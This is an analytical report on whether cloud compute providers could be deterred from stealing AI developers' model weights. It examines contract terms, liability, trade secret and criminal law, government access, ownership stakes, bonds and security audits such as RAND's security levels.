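Customers with less bargaining power get weaker promises. Under its standard terms, CoreWeave may "access, read, preserve, and disclose any information" when it reasonably believes this is necessary for one of several purposes, including protecting its own property. Both AWS and CoreWeave can also change their standard terms at any time, and CoreWeave need not announce the change. Promises in these terms are therefore weak commitments compared with those in a negotiated contract, which neither side can change alone.

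Meta's contract also allows CoreWeave to give access to Meta's data only to people who need it and have a duty of confidentiality, and it requires Meta's approval for subcontractors. The confidentiality clause in AWS's agreement protects only AWS's own information, so a customer has to rely on the agreement's limits on how AWS can use the customer's data. AWS and its customers both keep the right to build competing products, so a rival Amazon model is not in itself a breach.

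A provider can learn about a customer's model without opening the weights. CoreWeave may collect statistics on how Meta uses its machines, provided they contain none of Meta's data and do not identify Meta. Data on chip use and network traffic might still reveal roughly how large a model is or how long it took to train. Law Insider's *Common use of Aggregate Statistics Clause in Contracts* lists three CoreWeave contracts with a stricter clause, under which the statistics must not be enough to reveal a customer's confidential information.

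Breach notices are useful after a break-in, but managers who had ordered a theft would be unlikely to report it. To detect such a theft, the developer would need a right to inspect, which AWS's agreement doesn't provide. Meta may question CoreWeave about its security practices and cut off CoreWeave's access to Meta's data if it doesn't cooperate, but this is closer to a right to request information than a right to inspect. CoreWeave's standard terms let customers audit the logs it uses to settle disputes, but that clause appears among the rules on refunds for downtime.

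Some contract clauses weaken the other deterrents. AWS customers may not make "any other public communication" about their use of its services, so a developer that announced a theft might be in breach of contract. CoreWeave generally needs Meta's written approval before it tells outsiders about a security incident. Arbitration hearings are also usually private. The victim can therefore recover some money under a contract while other customers are kept from learning what happened, which makes it harder for them to leave the provider or keep a shared record of such incidents.

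A developer whose weights were stolen might also want to stop paying, but AWS and CoreWeave both forbid customers from withholding fees because of a claim against the provider, so the developer would have to keep paying while it sued.

Under its standard terms, CoreWeave could take about seven months, counting the recovery period, to delete a departing developer's data, including model weights. Anthropic replaced Claude Opus 5 within about two months, so a model could lose most of its value before CoreWeave had to delete it.

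Meta's contract has one clause that covers a change in G, which lets Meta end the contract if a direct competitor of Meta takes control of CoreWeave. The clause would not help if CoreWeave began to train rival models itself, which would raise the temptation just as much. CoreWeave's *EU Data Act Addendum* gives customers covered by that law a broader right to leave for any reason on two months' notice.

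### How much a provider would owe

A liability cap based on a year's fees may have little to do with what the customer's weights are worth. Anthropic's research computing bill of at least $5.93 billion for the first half of 2026 is a rough guide to the cost of its newest models. The caps in Anthropic's contracts are not public, but if AWS's standard cap applied to its agreement with Amazon, the cap would average about $11 billion a year, enough to cover that bill.

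The same cap would be far too low in other cases. Anthropic's agreement with Microsoft began in November 2026 and averages about $570 million a month. If Microsoft took the weights after one month, it would owe at most a tenth of the research bill. A small provider that ran the same model for $100 million a year would owe at most 1.7 percent of that bill. If a theft ruined Anthropic, even $11 billion would be less than 1 percent of what the company was worth when it went public.

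The cap may not matter, because AWS also excludes most of the losses a theft would cause. It accepts no liability for "the value of your content" or for lost profits, revenues or customers. A developer whose weights were stolen might be able to claim little more than the cost of investigating the theft and moving its models.

Meta's contract with CoreWeave is more generous but ambiguous. CoreWeave's liability has no general cap for a breach of confidentiality, but it is capped for breaking the rules on customer data or security, and the contract says that breaking those rules does not count as a breach of confidentiality. The confidentiality section mainly covers disclosure to outsiders, while the ban on copying information is in the security section. A provider that studied the weights in private would therefore have a good argument that the cap applied.

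These limits may not apply to deliberate theft. AWS accepts unlimited liability to customers in the European Union for gross negligence and willful misconduct. Its American terms make an exception only for liability that the law doesn't allow it to limit. In New York, whose law governs CoreWeave's contracts, courts generally refuse to apply a cap to intentional wrongdoing. But in *Metropolitan Life v. Noble Lowndes* (1994), the state's highest court decided that an exception for "willful acts" did not cover a company that had abandoned a contract out of financial self-interest. Stealing secrets is worse than abandoning an unprofitable job, so the developer would probably win, though the provider could cite this case in its defense.

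The developer could instead ask for a contract that fixes the damages in advance. With a 3 percent chance of discovery, damages alone would deter a theft only if they were more than 33 times the gain. American courts enforce a fixed sum if it is a reasonable estimate of the harm, and otherwise treat it as an unenforceable penalty, so the parties cannot make up for a low chance of discovery by setting very large damages.

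### Trade secret law

A developer can also sue under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a 2016 US law. The developer must prove that it took reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and that the information is valuable because others do not know it and cannot easily work it out. It must also prove that the defendant acquired, disclosed or used the secret improperly. Breaking a duty of secrecy counts as improper, but independent development and reverse engineering do not.

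The weights of a closed model should qualify as trade secrets. They are expensive to produce, and a rival that queries the model through its public service can imitate it but can't read its weights. Storing the weights on a provider's machines does not make them public if the provider has a duty to protect them. A vague contract would help the provider argue that the developer had been careless, so clear terms are useful even if the damages clause is poor. Trade secret law is also a safer basis for a lawsuit than copyright, because US copyright requires a human author and a training program sets the weights.

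Proving use is harder. A provider with its own research staff would say it built its model independently, so the developer would need the kind of fingerprint or statistical evidence described earlier. The developer has three years to sue from when it discovers the theft or should have discovered it.

A court can order the provider to stop using the secret. This reduces G, because a provider that has built a product on stolen weights may have to withdraw it. The effect is small if the case takes two years and the weights are obsolete by then. A court can also award the developer's loss plus any further gain to the thief, and can add up to twice that amount if the theft was willful and malicious. In *Motorola Solutions v. Hytera* (2024), a federal appeals court upheld about $136 million in damages and another $272 million for willful and malicious theft against Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way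 radios that had used Motorola's stolen files and code.

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 also makes it a crime to steal a trade secret for the economic benefit of anyone other than its owner, knowing or intending that the theft will hurt the owner. A person can get up to ten years in prison. A company can face a fine of up to $5 million or three times the secret's value to the company, whichever is greater. That value includes the research costs the company avoided.

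If the provider's $1 billion gain is the only loss that the developer can prove, both the largest civil award and the largest fine are $3 billion. Adding both to the $20 billion of lost business brings L to $26 billion, so the theft would be unprofitable if the chance of discovery were above 3.8 percent. That is a real improvement on 5 percent, but still not enough at 3 percent. By itself, a penalty of three times the gain deters theft only if

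p × q × 3G > G,

which means that the chance of being both caught and held liable must be above one third. G cancels out, so the threshold is the same for a large theft as for a small one.

Prison may matter more than these sums, because prosecutors can still charge a manager who has left the provider and no longer shares its losses. The law also makes it easier for staff to report a theft. Employees are immune from liability under trade secret law if they reveal a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or government official to report a suspected crime. The immunity does not cover employees who go directly to the victim.

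### The Ding case and a host as defendant

Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, is the best-known recent example of an individual thief in the AI industry. He took documents on Google's chips and supercomputers, not model weights, so his case does not settle how courts will treat weights.

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years in prison, but prosecutors must prove that the thief intended the theft to benefit a foreign government or knew that it would. The judge threw out the seven espionage convictions in August because the evidence did not show such intent or knowledge, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). If an American provider took weights to improve its own model, prosecutors would have the same difficulty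 and would probably charge only ordinary trade secret theft.

Ding's punishment was light. On September 1, the judge sentenced him to a day less than 12 months, above the standard range of zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The judge called the theft brazen and said the standard range did not reflect its seriousness. Ding also had to pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. He is appealing. The US State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. These sums would not frighten someone hoping to sell weights for ten million dollars, though losing a career and a year of freedom is serious for most engineers.

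Theft by a provider would be harder to prove than Ding's. Ding moved files to a personal account, which no Google engineer had any reason to do, but a provider is supposed to have the weights. A developer would also have to give a court enough facts to make the theft plausible before demanding the provider's records. Once a lawsuit looks likely, the provider must preserve those records, and a court can punish it for destroying them. A contract could require the provider to keep logs for several years, so that it couldn't routinely delete them before anyone became suspicious.

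The provider would find it harder to limit the blame than Ding did. Under US law, a company is generally responsible for a crime that an employee commits on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. If an engineer copied weights to help the provider's research division, the provider could be guilty even if no executive had approved it. The provider probably would not be guilty if the engineer meant to sell the weights privately.

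Prosecuting a company can take much longer than prosecuting a person. US prosecutors accused the Chinese state-owned Pangang Group of taking part in the theft of a titanium pigment process from the chemical company DuPont. Walter Liew, an engineer who had sold the secrets, was sentenced to 15 years in prison in 2014. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* reports that prosecutors dropped the case against Pangang in July 2026. Pangang had spent years arguing that American courts had no power over it. Microsoft or Amazon could not make that argument, but either could afford a long defense.

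### SpaceXAI's agreements with Anthropic

SpaceXAI's contracts with Anthropic show how much outsiders can learn about a major hosting deal. Under the terms as of June 2026, either company could give 90 days' notice of termination after the first three months, so the arrangement could have ended by early November. The companies later amended it. According to Cape Fear Advisors, neither can now give notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. The first could therefore end in April at the earliest, and the second at the end of May.

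The longer first period gives Anthropic a more secure supply of computing, but it also means Anthropic would take longer to punish a theft by leaving. If Anthropic had discovered a theft in December 2026, it could not have used the 90-day clause to leave either agreement before April 2027. It would also have owed about $9 billion in rent for the notice period if all the capacity were in use. SpaceXAI would receive that rent whether or not it had stolen anything, so the rent does not deter theft. Most contracts let a customer leave sooner after a serious breach, but the companies have not disclosed whether these do.

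After the first period, the 90-day clause lets Anthropic punish a theft fairly quickly by ending the contract. It also lets SpaceXAI create a last period by giving notice itself. Anthropic's rent will then end in 90 days whatever SpaceXAI does with the weights, so SpaceXAI is restrained only by the risk of damages, prosecution and losing other customers. Anthropic could respond to the notice by moving its newest models elsewhere, if it had room for them. Elon Musk said SpaceX had asked for the short term, so an early end would not necessarily mean the relationship had gone wrong.

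The day after Anthropic announced the deal in May, Musk wrote that SpaceX could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity." The newsletter Sensemaker points out that he made this claim in a social media post and did not define harm or offer any appeal. A post cannot normally add a term to a signed contract. Unless the agreements contain a similar clause, SpaceXAI would have to wait until it could give notice or find another legal reason to stop service.

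A provider's right to take back its machines would not give it a right to the weights on them. But if SpaceXAI locked Anthropic out without warning, Anthropic could not delete its own files and would have to trust SpaceXAI to erase them while the two companies were in dispute. A careful contract would let the customer wipe its data before the provider regained control.

The companies have not disclosed whether these agreements provide for that. SpaceX did not file the agreements, and the companies' summaries cover prices, dates and exit rights, but not who may access the weights, whether Anthropic can inspect the machines or what SpaceXAI would owe after a theft. Secret terms are just as binding, but other developers can't tell what SpaceXAI promised, and would find it harder to judge an accusation that it had broken those promises.

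### Orders from governments

Courts do not enforce promises to break the law, so no contract can oblige a provider to refuse a lawful government order. AWS makes an exception to its promises for any "binding order of a governmental body," and says it will tell the customer about the order unless the law forbids it. CoreWeave promised to make reasonable efforts to warn Meta in advance when the law allows, so that Meta could challenge an order at Meta's own expense. After giving Meta a reasonable time to respond, CoreWeave could hand over what the order required without owing Meta anything.

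American courts may still be able to order a provider to hand over weights stored abroad. Microsoft contested a 2013 warrant for a customer's emails that it stored in Ireland, and the dispute reached the Supreme Court. Congress settled it in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires providers under US jurisdiction to produce data they control wherever they store it. The act lets a provider ask a court to cancel an order that conflicts with the law of certain partner countries, such as the United Kingdom, but only if the customer is a foreigner who lives outside the US, which excludes American developers.

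In June 2025, Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public procurement. He said he could not guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the US government without French approval. He added that this had never happened, and that the company resisted requests it considered unfounded. His testimony concerned public sector data, but if the CLOUD Act applies to model weights, a provider would have to give a developer the same answer about them.

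The CLOUD Act may not apply to model weights. It extends the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which deals with the contents of communications and with customer records. The 1986 act applies to companies that offer storage or computer processing to the public, and it includes data they create by processing what a customer has sent. It could therefore cover both weights that a developer uploads and weights it trains on the provider's machines. But it is unclear whether weights count as the contents of a communication, or whether a data center reserved for one customer counts as a service to the public. Courts do not appear to have decided either question.

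US investigators can copy model weights under an ordinary search warrant if they have good reason to expect evidence of a crime. An inquiry into whether one company had stolen another's model might meet this requirement, but a government that simply wanted to use the model would need another legal power. The Defense Production Act allows the president to make companies give priority to contracts needed for national defense, but it is doubtful that this includes handing over a customer's secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution, so the government might have to pay for weights that it took, although payment would not restore their secrecy.

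Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has required cloud providers to take measures to prevent foreign governments from accessing non-personal data held in the EU when that access would conflict with European law. The Act's definition of data is broad and probably includes weights. An American provider with a data center in Europe could therefore receive a US court order that it could not obey without breaking European law. A developer could avoid this conflict by choosing a provider with no business in the US, but the government of the country where the machines are can usually order that provider to hand over what is on them.

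## Ownership stakes, prepayments and rival models

A court can make a provider pay only after the developer has discovered and proved a theft. A provider could make its promise more credible by putting something valuable at risk beforehand, as rulers once did when they handed over relatives as hostages to secure a treaty. The economist Williamson (1983) argued in *Credible Commitments* that companies still give hostages in this sense, usually as specialized investments that they could not recover if the deal collapsed. Unlike the risk of a boycott, which customers impose, the provider accepts this risk voluntarily because it expects better terms in return.

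### Why anyone would give a hostage

*The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (Williamson, 1985) explains the bargain with a model of a supplier and a buyer. Suppose, with invented figures, that the supplier must first spend $10 on equipment with no other use, and that making the product then costs another $20. The product's value to the buyer is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. The buyer learns this value only after the supplier has bought the equipment, and can then take delivery or cancel. Competition keeps the supplier's average profit at zero.

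If the buyer can cancel for free, the supplier has to recover the cost of the equipment from the orders that go ahead, so the price P must satisfy

(1 − P/100) × (P − 20) = 10.

This gives a price of about $35.50. The buyer cancels whenever the product is worth less than that, even if it is worth more than the $20 it would still cost to make. If the buyer instead agrees to forfeit $10 to the supplier when it cancels, the supplier can lower the price to $30, and the buyer takes delivery whenever the product is worth more than $20. The buyer's average gain rises from $20.80 to $22, so it benefits from giving the $10 hostage.

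In the model, the best hostage is worth what the supplier would lose from a cancellation, both to the buyer who gives it and to the supplier who holds it. Cash meets both conditions, but Williamson warns that the supplier might provoke a cancellation to keep the money or exaggerate what it spent on equipment, and that the two sides may haggle over events the contract didn't foresee. The danger is greatest if the supplier could use its equipment to enter the buyer's market. When a hostage only has to show that the giver is reliable, it need not be worth anything to the holder, so Williamson advises a king who loves two daughters equally to offer the ugly one.

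The credibility of a provider's promise not to take a developer's model weights depends on what the provider would lose by breaking it. A hostage, meaning an asset the provider forfeits if it breaks the promise, therefore deters theft as effectively as cash even if the developer has no use for it. A hostage the developer cannot use also gives the developer no reason to falsely claim a theft, but it would not compensate a developer whose weights were stolen.

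### Google and Amazon as shareholders

Google and Amazon would lose money if a theft damaged Anthropic, because they own part of it. Since Anthropic's share offering in November 2026, Amazon has owned 14.7 percent of the company and Google 13.7 percent, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026) puts Anthropic's value on December 4 at about $1.66 trillion, which makes the stakes worth about $244 billion and $227 billion. Amazon also holds notes that it can exchange for more shares. Those shares would bring its position to about $438 billion, although it has paid in only $13 billion so far, based on figures in Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026).

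If a provider owns a share s of a developer worth V, and a theft destroys a fraction d of that value, the provider loses s × d × V. A theft that reduced Anthropic's value by 1 percent would cost Google about $2.3 billion. Lost business and damages deter a provider only if someone might catch it, but the shares lose value even if a theft stays secret, as long as it hurts the developer's business. The test for a credible promise becomes

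p × L > G − s × d × V.

In the earlier example, a provider gains $1 billion by secretly studying a rival's weights. Google would lose money on that theft if the theft reduced Anthropic's value by more than 0.44 percent, even if no one could ever discover it.

But secret study may not do that much damage. If the thief merely saves research costs, Anthropic may lose almost nothing. If Google used what it learned to win customers, and every dollar it gained cost Anthropic a dollar, Google would lose only 13.7 cents per dollar through its shares. The chance of discovery needed to deter the theft would fall from 5 percent to 4.3 percent. If the chance were 3 percent, Google would have to own 40 percent of Anthropic to be deterred. For the current stake to deter a theft with no chance of discovery, Anthropic would have to lose more than seven dollars for every dollar Google gained. A price war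 could have that effect, but Google would be unlikely to start one with a model it wanted to keep secret.

Model weights lose their commercial value quickly, which also limits the damage from a single theft. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, and that freely downloadable models are about four months behind the best closed ones. Stealing one model therefore puts a few months of sales at risk, while most of Anthropic's value depends on models it has yet to build. A provider that copied every new model would do much more harm, and would lose more on its Anthropic shares.

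If someone discovered the theft, Anthropic's value might fall further as customers and investors lost confidence. At a 3 percent chance of discovery, a further fall of about 6 percent would be enough to deter Google, and one of about 3 percent would deter Amazon, counting its notes. Owning shares slightly weakens the deterrent effect of damages, because a part owner gets back some of what it pays. If Google paid Anthropic $3 billion in damages, its stake would gain about $0.4 billion.

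A provider's managers might not notice any of these losses. Anthropic's shares rose from a low of $73.85 on November 25 to $122.18 on December 3, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*, so a 1 percent change would be hard to notice among the daily swings. The stake as a whole does matter to Amazon's top executives, since Amazon recorded a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion from it in the first quarter of 2026 (Fortune, 2026). But the head of Amazon's model research is presumably responsible for Amazon's models, not its investments.

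Shares also make a weak hostage because the owner can sell them. Amazon must keep its shares for six months to a year after the offering, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. After that, a provider could sell before news of a theft got out, though trading on such a secret would be a crime. But the developer cannot seize the shares on a pretext, because it never holds them and the penalty comes through a fall in their market price.

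Google's and Amazon's shares in Anthropic give them little of the access to company secrets that large investors sometimes have, particularly those with a board seat. The shares are Class N stock, which has no votes except where the law requires them. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic described the holders of this class as mainly "strategic business partners". Anthropic's founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters. Delaware law lets shareholders inspect some company records for a proper purpose, but copying a competitor's model would not be one. A provider that wants the weights can get them much more easily from the machines it operates.

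Owning shares in a customer probably gives a compute provider more reason to guard the customer's weights against thieves than to refrain from taking them itself. If hackers steal Claude's weights from an Amazon data center, Amazon gains nothing and its stake in Anthropic loses value, so it has an extra reason to pay for good security. This reason is weaker for Microsoft and SpaceXAI, which also host Claude on a large scale. Amazon and Google are the only significant shareholders that Anthropic has disclosed, so any stake held by Microsoft or SpaceXAI is probably below 5 percent.

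### Paying whether or not the machines run

Under most of its hosting contracts, Anthropic is the party that has given a "hostage" in Williamson's sense. It must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft "regardless of actual usage", and it cannot cancel the bulk of its roughly $450 billion in cloud agreements, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in the newsletter thezvi. Williamson's model explains why a customer would agree to this. A provider that spends billions of dollars on a data center for one customer wants protection in case the customer changes its mind, and it offers better terms in return.

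This hostage protects the provider's investment but not the developer's weights, and it can even make theft more attractive. A data center built for one customer is a hostage from the provider because it would stand partly empty if the customer left, but the provider loses less if the customer has to keep paying for the empty machines. The provider in the earlier example loses $20 billion if its customers leave the year after a theft. If their contracts forced them to keep paying for another seven years, its loss would be worth only about $10.3 billion today, and the chance of discovery needed to deter the theft would rise from 5 percent to almost 10 percent. A right to end the contract after a serious breach avoids this problem if the developer can prove the breach.

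Prepayment also exposes the developer to what economists call hold-up, in which one side demands better terms after the other has made an investment it cannot recover. Suppose a developer has prepaid $5 billion for computing. Switching providers would cost it another $8 billion, with $5 billion going to replacement machines and $3 billion to adapting its software to the new provider's chips. The current provider could therefore demand nearly $8 billion more, and the developer would still be better off paying. Before signing, the developer could have made providers compete for its business. Williamson calls the loss of this competition after signing the "fundamental transformation".

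A provider could deliver new chips late or reserve the best ones for its own models instead of openly raising the price. Anthropic warned investors that cloud providers might favor their own models in pricing, placement or access to computing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. A provider might also ask for broader access to the machines' memory, supposedly for maintenance, or refuse an inspection. A developer that depended on the provider might accept either, or decide not to pursue a suspicion.

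Vague conditions for ending service, such as the undefined "harm" in Elon Musk's post about taking back SpaceX's computers, would make it easier for a provider to keep a prepayment on a pretext. A developer is safer if the contract lists the grounds for ending service and requires the provider to refund unused payments.

### A bond from the provider

The provider could give a hostage by depositing money with a neutral escrow agent, which it would forfeit if an arbitrator found that it had taken the weights. The deposit would have to be as large as the damages needed to deter the theft in the earlier example, which are $13.3 billion if the arbitrator always recognized a theft. Unlike with damages, the provider could not avoid the loss by refusing to pay or going bankrupt first.

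Google could afford such a bond, but a smaller host probably could not. If the deposit earned 4 percent a year and Google could have earned 10 percent elsewhere, tying up $13.3 billion would cost it about $0.8 billion a year. That is roughly 5 percent of what Anthropic has agreed to pay Google in an average year, and Google might pass the cost on to Anthropic. CoreWeave (2026), a smaller host, reported operating income of $207 million for the third quarter and net interest expense of $846 million. It expected to collect about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits from customers within three months. Because it needs its customers' money to build data centers, it is in no position to lock up its own money in a bond.

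If the developer received the forfeited money, it might be tempted to leak its own weights and blame the provider. Paying the money to a charity would remove that temptation, but a provider caught stealing could then offer the developer $5 billion to drop its complaint. The developer would prefer this to a charity receiving $13.3 billion, so the provider would have far less at risk than it appeared to. Preventing such a deal would require the escrow agent to act on the arbitrator's finding even if the developer withdrew its complaint. The developer could receive compensation for its proven loss, with the rest going to charity. American courts might still reject a very large forfeiture as a penalty.

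A developer could also build up a bond gradually by holding back part of the rent. If Anthropic paid a fifth of Google's average rent into escrow and the agent released each payment after two years, the account would grow to about $6.6 billion. Adding this to the $20 billion of business at risk would reduce the necessary chance of discovery from 5 percent to about 3.8 percent.

Williamson describes another method, in which some franchise chains require shop owners to rent their premises from the chain on short leases. An owner who damages the brand can lose the premises and the money spent fitting them out. Similarly, a developer could control a building and let a provider install and run machines in it. An evicted provider could take its chips away, but would lose much of what it had spent on cooling and wiring.

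A customer needs bargaining power to get any of these arrangements. While computing capacity is scarce, a provider can usually find another customer that will pay in advance without asking for a bond.

### Hosts without a model of their own

A provider that trains no models has less use for stolen weights. On October 21, 2026, CoreWeave described itself as "not a competing model provider" and promised not to use customers' weights, data or outputs to improve "its own models". The mention of its own models is a little odd for a company that presents itself as neutral. It may refer only to small models that support CoreWeave's software, but the promise does not stop the company from training larger ones. CoreWeave announced technical controls at the same time, and one of its executives said that customers should not have to take the company's word for how it handles their models.

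A neutral provider with no research division cannot use a customer's weights to improve its own next model, so the $1 billion gain from private study in the example falls to almost nothing. It could still sell a copy, but then the buyer's staff would also know about the theft. If twenty people knew, the chance of discovery would be about 18 percent, as in the earlier example of informants. At that rate, a theft that brought in $1 billion would be unprofitable if discovery cost the provider more than about $5.5 billion. The buyer would also want to test the model before paying, and would have to trust the provider not to sell more copies.

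The neutral host could instead sell access to the stolen model itself. This might be worth more to the host than to Google, which already has a strong model, because the host would gain a new business. But customers would probably notice if a company without a research staff suddenly offered a model as good as Claude.

Outsiders can check whether a provider competes with its customers much more easily than whether it has copied their weights. A company that sells its own model has to advertise it, and training a large one takes many researchers and chips. So if a provider promises not to compete, its customers have a good chance of learning when it breaks the promise, but not of learning whether it copied their weights first.

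CoreWeave also has a commercial reason to stay neutral. It says it serves nine of the ten leading model developers, and at the end of September it expected $132.5 billion in future revenue from signed contracts. If it began to compete with its customers, some might not renew. But revenue overstates what it has at stake, because at the third quarter's operating margin of about 6 percent, those contracts would bring in only about $7.5 billion in operating income, before interest on CoreWeave's debts.

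Neutral hosts can also become competitors. Amazon rented out computers for years before it trained advanced models of its own. CoreWeave is adding services that bring it closer to its customers' work. *CoreWeave makes the case for an open, full-stack AI cloud* (Faye, 2026) describes a strategy of offering tools and partners that help customers improve their models and agents. One tool, ARIA, analyzes customers' experiments and suggests what to try next. Customers choose whether to use ARIA, but a host that helps with their research has more chance to learn from it. Williamson's argument about specialized equipment also implies that a company with huge data centers could start training models more cheaply than most.

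A company that isn't neutral may also buy a neutral host. Meta can leave CoreWeave if a direct competitor takes control, but other customers need similar terms and enough time to delete their weights before the new owner takes over. A contract could give customers the same right if the host begins training a large model itself.

### More hosts, or none

Developers can reduce hold-up by using several providers. Anthropic can shift some work from Google to Amazon if Google treats it badly, so Google has less to gain from making unreasonable demands. But using more providers also creates more places where the weights could leak. If each provider had an independent 2 percent chance of leaking a model in a given year, a developer using five providers would face an almost 10 percent chance of at least one leak that year.

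Using several hosts also reduces what each has to lose. Suppose the provider in the example earns its yearly $2 billion from a single developer, which then divides the work equally among five providers. Each now earns $0.4 billion a year and has $4 billion to lose, but still gets a complete copy of the weights. The theft is worth as much as before, so the chance of discovery needed to deter it rises from 5 percent to 25 percent.

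A developer could limit this problem by giving its newest models to one or two trusted hosts and older models to the rest. With two hosts instead of five, the yearly chance of a leak in the example would be about 4 percent. This works well for unreleased models, which have no customers. It would be costly for released ones, since Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old and two hosts might not have enough computing capacity to meet demand.

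A developer could go further and own the machines. In one version of Williamson's model, the buyer owns the specialized equipment and lends it to whichever supplier offers the lowest price. If that supplier makes unreasonable demands, the buyer moves the equipment to a competitor. This works for equipment that the buyer can move, such as the dies that shape metal parts. A developer could move racks of chips, but not the building or its power supply.

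Many companies seem to want this kind of control. In CoreWeave and Humatica's *Humatica Study Finds Two in Three Enterprises Now Depend on AI*, 73 percent of the business leaders interviewed cited proprietary knowledge as a reason to move important work to infrastructure they control, while only 36 percent cited cost. CoreWeave, which sells such infrastructure, sponsored the study, and the researchers conducted only a little over 30 interviews.

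Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, enough to build some data centers of its own. But industry estimates from 2025 put the cost of a data center for advanced AI at around $50 billion per gigawatt, mostly for chips, so this would have paid for fewer than three gigawatts. New sites also take years to build, and a developer that runs its own machines has to guard them without the security staff of a company like Google.

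A developer could compromise by leasing a building and running its own machines there. The landlord's staff may be able to enter the building, but they don't need control of the software that starts the machines. The developer would still have to trust its own employees and the makers of its chips. A landlord that does not train AI models would have little use for the weights except to sell them.

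## Audits by outside parties

A developer that has to keep its weights in another company's data center can ask for an audit, in which an independent firm checks the provider's records, equipment and staff against written requirements. This raises the chance of discovering that the provider has broken its commitments.

Suppose that a theft has a chance p₀ of coming to light without an audit, and that an audit independently uncovers it with chance a. Then

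p = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (1 − a).

In the earlier example of secret study, p is 3 percent without an audit and has to exceed 5 percent, so the audit needs only about a 2.1 percent chance of uncovering the theft. The audit has to be much more likely to uncover the theft if the provider has less to lose. If SpaceX could replace a lost customer within a month, p would have to exceed 32 percent, and the audit would need about a 30 percent chance of uncovering the theft.

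Audits are better suited to checking whether a provider secures the weights carefully than whether it has copied them. A provider that hires too few guards or runs outdated software does so for months, so an auditor can notice at any time of year. Copying a terabyte of weights takes 13 minutes and may leave no trace except a log entry.

### What the common certificates cover

Most providers already pay for audits of their general security. In a SOC 2 audit, the provider describes its system and security measures, and an accounting firm gives an opinion on them using criteria from the professional body of American accountants. A Type I report covers the design of the measures on a single day, while a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three months to a year. Every SOC 2 report covers security, but the provider chooses whether to include confidentiality, the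 category closest to a promise to protect weights.

Auditors test many of these measures by sampling. If a provider approved 2,000 requests for access to its machines in a year, one of them improperly, an auditor who examines 25 has a 1.25 percent chance of picking the improper one. Examining 42 would raise the chance to the 2.1 percent needed in the example. But sampling approvals catches only thieves who filed a request, and an executive who wanted a rival's weights would be unlikely to file one.

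ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certification firm checks whether the company has identified its risks, chosen measures against them and monitored its own performance. The certificate lasts three years, and the firm makes a shorter visit in each year between full audits. The company decides which sites and services the certificate covers, and can leave out any of the standard's 93 listed measures if it justifies the omission.

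FedRAMP is the US government's program for approving the cloud services that federal agencies use. Its High level has about 400 requirements. An accredited assessor tests the service before approval and retests part of it every year. The provider also reports on newly found vulnerabilities every month. This is the strictest of the three, but here too the provider normally hires and pays the assessor.

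Specialized AI hosts advertise the same kinds of certificate. In *Security built for high-stakes AI*, Fluidstack offers customers a SOC 2 Type II report, an ISO 27001 certificate and the results of an October 2024 penetration test (an attempted break-in by hired hackers). Crusoe (2026) announced that it had met ISO 27001 and ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI. Such certificates help a developer avoid careless hosts, but the standards behind them have no requirements written for model weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes outside checks of weight protection as far less developed than ordinary security audits.

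### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organization RAND, provides the usual standard for assessing the security of model weights. It defines five security levels by the attackers that a system at each level could probably stop, and lists measures for each. Every level includes the measures of those below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
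|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, guarded data centers |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Software that makes weights hard to copy, constant penetration testing |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Confidential computing, hardware limits on outgoing data, compliance with FedRAMP High |
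| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access |

Compliance with FedRAMP High is only one item on the SL4 list, so a provider could have that approval and still fall well short of SL4. RAND offered the lists as a starting point for security teams, not as a standard for auditors to apply, and the experts it consulted disagreed considerably about the higher levels.

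The levels are also poorly suited to judging whether a provider is honest. RAND ranked attackers mainly by their skill and resources, but a provider's executives need little of either to steal weights, since they control the data center. SL3 covers insiders and industrial spies, but RAND was advising AI developers on their own security, and it counted the use of a cloud provider's data centers as a precaution at SL1. Passing an audit against SL3 would therefore be good evidence that a provider guards weights carefully, but not that it would refrain from taking them itself, unless the auditors treated its executives as possible thieves.

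In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in 2025, wants to give AI developers the option of reaching it by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The weights would be kept in enclaves on a network with no outside connections, where only approved code could run. Nobody could enter the most sensitive areas alone.

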